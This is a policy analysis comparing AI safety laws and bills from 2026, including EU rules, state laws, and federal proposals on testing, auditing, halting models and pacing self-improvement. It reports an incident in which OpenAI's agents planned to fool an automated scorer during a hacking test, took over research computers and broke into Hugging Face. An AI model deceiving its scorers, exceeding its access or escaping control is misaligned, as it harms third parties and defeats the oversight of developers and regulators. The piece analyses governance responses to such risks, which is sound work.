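The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, starting at a tenth of California's computing threshold. A code of practice, which sets out one way to meet these duties, names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. California's definition has no equivalent to harmful manipulation.

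Under the code, developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, justify them, test their models against them and report serious incidents. The code does not set a threshold in deaths or money. Developers can therefore consider harms that are hard to count, but two companies can reach different conclusions about the same danger.

Signing the code is voluntary, and OpenAI has signed. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that neither the code nor the European Commission's guidelines are binding, though the guidelines carry weight because only the Commission enforces this part of the Act. The Act also lets the Commission restrict or recall a model, a power that California and New York lack.

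### Whether the Hugging Face break-in would count

California and New York mostly define a critical safety incident by its results. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, so the law might not have required OpenAI to report it.

A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, this applies only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and doesn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents planned to fool an automated scorer during a test designed to provoke hacking, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the exception for tests applies.

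The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal draft from June 2026, would cover incidents in which nobody has been harmed yet. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws and finds that the draft leaves out deception.

The AI Kill Switch Act fits the case even less well, although Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. It covers only systems a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The break-in began inside a test, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased model.

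The European guidelines come closer, because they count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure as serious incidents. This definition would plausibly cover the agents' takeover of OpenAI's research computers, but it is less clear whether it would cover the damage to Hugging Face.

### The White House accord and the government's reviews

The US government has so far relied on voluntary arrangements. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. The accord is mainly about having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump calls this approach "self-policing".

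*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the White House's Super Intelligence Force told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The accord is voluntary, so a company that missed the deadline would break a promise but not a law. A company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor, even if no audit had been completed.

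The government also reviews models before release. Under an executive order signed two days before the June draft, it asks developers for early access to their models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The order's reviews are voluntary and focus on hacking. Much of the government's work with developers goes through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that Congress has never formally authorised.

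Developers may have less choice than the word "voluntary" suggests. Hashim and his co-authors write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The government can also use export controls. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Anthropic said these controls halted access to two of its models on 12 June and that access returned on 1 July. The government therefore has some power to stop a model, but no statute sets out what evidence it needs or how a company can appeal.

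### Three bills in December

Three bills before Congress in early December would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Anthropic has also circulated a draft that would make blocking a model much harder.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who can stop a model | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | government evaluators inside companies | the Commerce Secretary | limits on pace, required human oversight |
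| MONITOR Act | independent organisations | the regulator, by withholding approval | no direct limit |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | independent organisations | the Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | disclosure and audits |
| Anthropic's draft | registered evaluators, whom companies may pay | a federal judge, at Commerce's request | not a ground for a halt |

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on LessWrong, calls it "a visibility bill at heart", but one with a "big stick". Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish reports and disclose incidents. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would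 also need a published safety framework and a yearly independent audit, according to the analysis.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order suspending the development, release or internal use of a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". The order could therefore apply to a model that had never been released to the public.

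Trahan revised the bill in November without Obernolte, who has not signed on to the changes. Her version would add disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, is a licensing bill that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff had already argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that every company, not only the willing ones, should have truly independent monitors. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023.

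Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must satisfy the regulator before a model goes on the market, so a slow or understaffed regulator delays safe models. Under FRONTIER the burden falls on the government, because a model can go on sale unless the Secretary finds an imminent danger and issues an emergency order. A dangerous model can therefore reach the market if the Secretary acts too slowly.

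Hashim and his colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, released it as a discussion draft. (Senator Mark Warner has used the same name for a separate proposal.) The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release, and would require models to meet government safety standards. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, which would make it easier for a company in Hugging Face's position to claim its costs.

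### SAFE's power over the pace of research

SAFE would also let CAISI make companies set limits on how fast their models' abilities grow, and keep to them. The limits could instead apply to what goes into building frontier models, presumably including computing power.

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as they used to. If CAISI limited a company improving at that rate to 1.5 times the earlier pace, progress that would have taken 12 months would take about 15. The company could still build the same models, but evaluators would have about three more months to study them.

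A bound on capability targets the danger directly, but a company can measure a model's abilities only after at least some training, so it might exceed the bound by accident and have to hold back a finished model. Computing power is easier to measure in advance but is a poorer guide to the danger, because a better method can produce a stronger model with the same computing power. The draft permits either kind of bound, so CAISI could use both.

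The draft would also let CAISI require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and his co-authors conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. That is a reasonable reading, but CAISI would still have to define "meaningful" and choose to use the power. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose head answers to the president, so an administration opposed to slowing AI could leave the power unused.

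Other proposals on self-improvement start by collecting information. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems research and develop later models on their own. In a release, Rep. Whitesides's office presents the bill as a response to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asking the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Monitoring burdens companies less than a limit would, and without it CAISI would have little basis for setting one.

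### Anthropic's draft and the missing nuclear risk

Anthropic's draft, which Politico revealed in October, would require developers to test models, publish safety plans and report major incidents. Independent evaluators would assess them and tell the Commerce Department of any "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours. The underlying framework applies to developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual research spending above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

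To stop a model under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The draft would bar other federal agencies from suspending a model themselves.

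News reports stress the draft's likeness to SB 53, but the likeness is mainly in the numbers. The list of harms is narrower.

| Text | Weapons | Other harms named | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, evading control | more than 50 people or $1 billion, in one incident |
| European code | chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | cyberattack, loss of control, manipulation | no fixed number |
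| June House draft | weapons of mass destruction | cyberattack, harmful action without human oversight | more than 50 people or $1 billion |
| Anthropic's draft | biological | cyberattack, escape from control | more than 50 people or $1 billion, and imminent |

The row for the June draft follows the definition in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Under Anthropic's list, a judge could not halt a model for helping someone design a nuclear or chemical weapon, however strong the evidence. Anthropic may have left out nuclear weapons because fissile material is hard to obtain, or because a private company cannot assess the danger. But the government has the experts and classified information to assess it. Anthropic's own policy treats chemical weapons together with biological ones. Adding nuclear and chemical weapons to the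 list would place little burden on developers if their models cannot help design them.

Amodei's proposal of 30 November goes further than his company's draft, because it does not limit blocking to cases of imminent disaster.

### Proposals for outright bans

On 4 December, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published its proposed *AI Threat Prevention Act*. The act would require independent safety tests before anyone used or deployed the systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones. The proposal's summary mentions cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and systems that evade human control, but not nuclear weapons.

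A proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, similar to the current penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026).

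Their bill defines superintelligence partly by three abilities: speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without permission, and continuing to operate when a person tries to shut it down. Existing models have shown the first two to some degree. If any one ability were enough to meet the definition, the ban might cover products now on sale. If all three were required, the ban would apply mostly to future models, and developers could dispute whether a particular model would resist a shutdown.

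### Burden, China and influence

Opponents of strict rules say such rules would slow American companies while Chinese ones continued. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the June draft, warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". She favored preemption, in which a federal law overrides state ones. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the preemption provision had already drawn significant pushback.

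A single national rule would be cheaper to follow than fifty state rules. But if Congress overrode state laws with a weaker one, the country would lose its only binding rules on catastrophic risk. Recent bills would instead set a federal minimum and leave stronger state laws in place. This would save companies less, since they might still face different rules in California and New York, though those two laws are now much alike.

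Most of the duties also fall only on very large developers, for whom an audit costs little compared with training a model. A licence or a limit on pace could cost them much more, because it would delay their products. The objection about China is therefore stronger against MONITOR and SAFE than against disclosure rules.

Some safeguards would help the United States compete. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing American companies' model parameters. If so, an American company that moves faster without better security also speeds up China. He suggests that Congress require companies to fix their security before training more powerful models.

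Others worry that large companies will write the rules. Anthropic would have to obey the law it drafted, and Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics call the proposal autocratic. The draft would let companies pay their own evaluators. It forbids payment that depends on the result, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient. SAFE avoids this problem by using government evaluators, if the government can hire enough of them. The June draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year for all its work.

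### Waiting for fifty deaths, and waiting 18 months

The threshold in Anthropic's draft concerns expected harm, so a judge could act before anyone died. Critics also say that the draft lets companies set an acceptable number of deaths, but this misreads the threshold.

The word "imminent" is a greater obstacle. Suppose a model created a 1 per cent chance each year of an attack that killed a million people. The expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year, 200 times the draft's figure, yet a judge might not consider the attack imminent. By the time an attack was clearly imminent, halting the model might not stop it, because the attacker could already have the help they needed.

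A strict test can be defended because halting a widely used model would disrupt many businesses, and a court can protect a company from an arbitrary or political decision. Judges can also act quickly in emergencies. But the test would suit a permanent ban better than a short suspension, which does less damage if it is mistaken. A law could let the Commerce Department suspend a model for a few days on weaker evidence, then require a judge's approval to continue.

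Most of SAFE's measures would start only 18 months after it became law, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. Even if SAFE became law on the next Congress's first day, in January 2027, those measures would not begin until July 2028. If the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete continued to double every 4.7 months, it would grow about fourteenfold over 18 months. Wiblin expects that companies may be able to fully automate AI research as soon as 2027. If he is right, SAFE's rules on human oversight would take effect after the change they are meant to govern.

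A new regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, and rushed standards could be useless or easy to evade. Reporting and evaluator access need less preparation. CAISI already works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so Congress could require both within months and leave the detailed standards until later. The much less demanding AI Kill Switch Act would require rules within 90 days.

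### Votes in the new Congress

Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Unfinished bills lapse when the old Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote. If all the Democrats agreed, they would need four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Trump has opposed anything that might hinder the AI industry, so the override threshold probably matters more for a strict bill.

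Wiblin thinks Congress could reach a supermajority for some measures, including better protection of model parameters and perhaps incident reporting, whistleblower protections and kill switches. Congress could attach others to bills that a president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. He doubts that a supermajority yet exists for rules that would slow development, and expects one to form only after another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face break-in. He urges people to draft good legislation now because Congress may act in haste after such an incident.

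In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. But lawmakers have not agreed on what a final bill should contain or whether it should override state laws. The framework the White House sent Congress in March concerned children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education. Democrats may find it easier to agree with Trump on those subjects than on the catastrophic harms their own bills address.

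States may act before Congress does, because state laws do not need the president's signature and Democrats will hold 30 governorships after winning six more. Wiblin wants California to take further steps until Congress acts.
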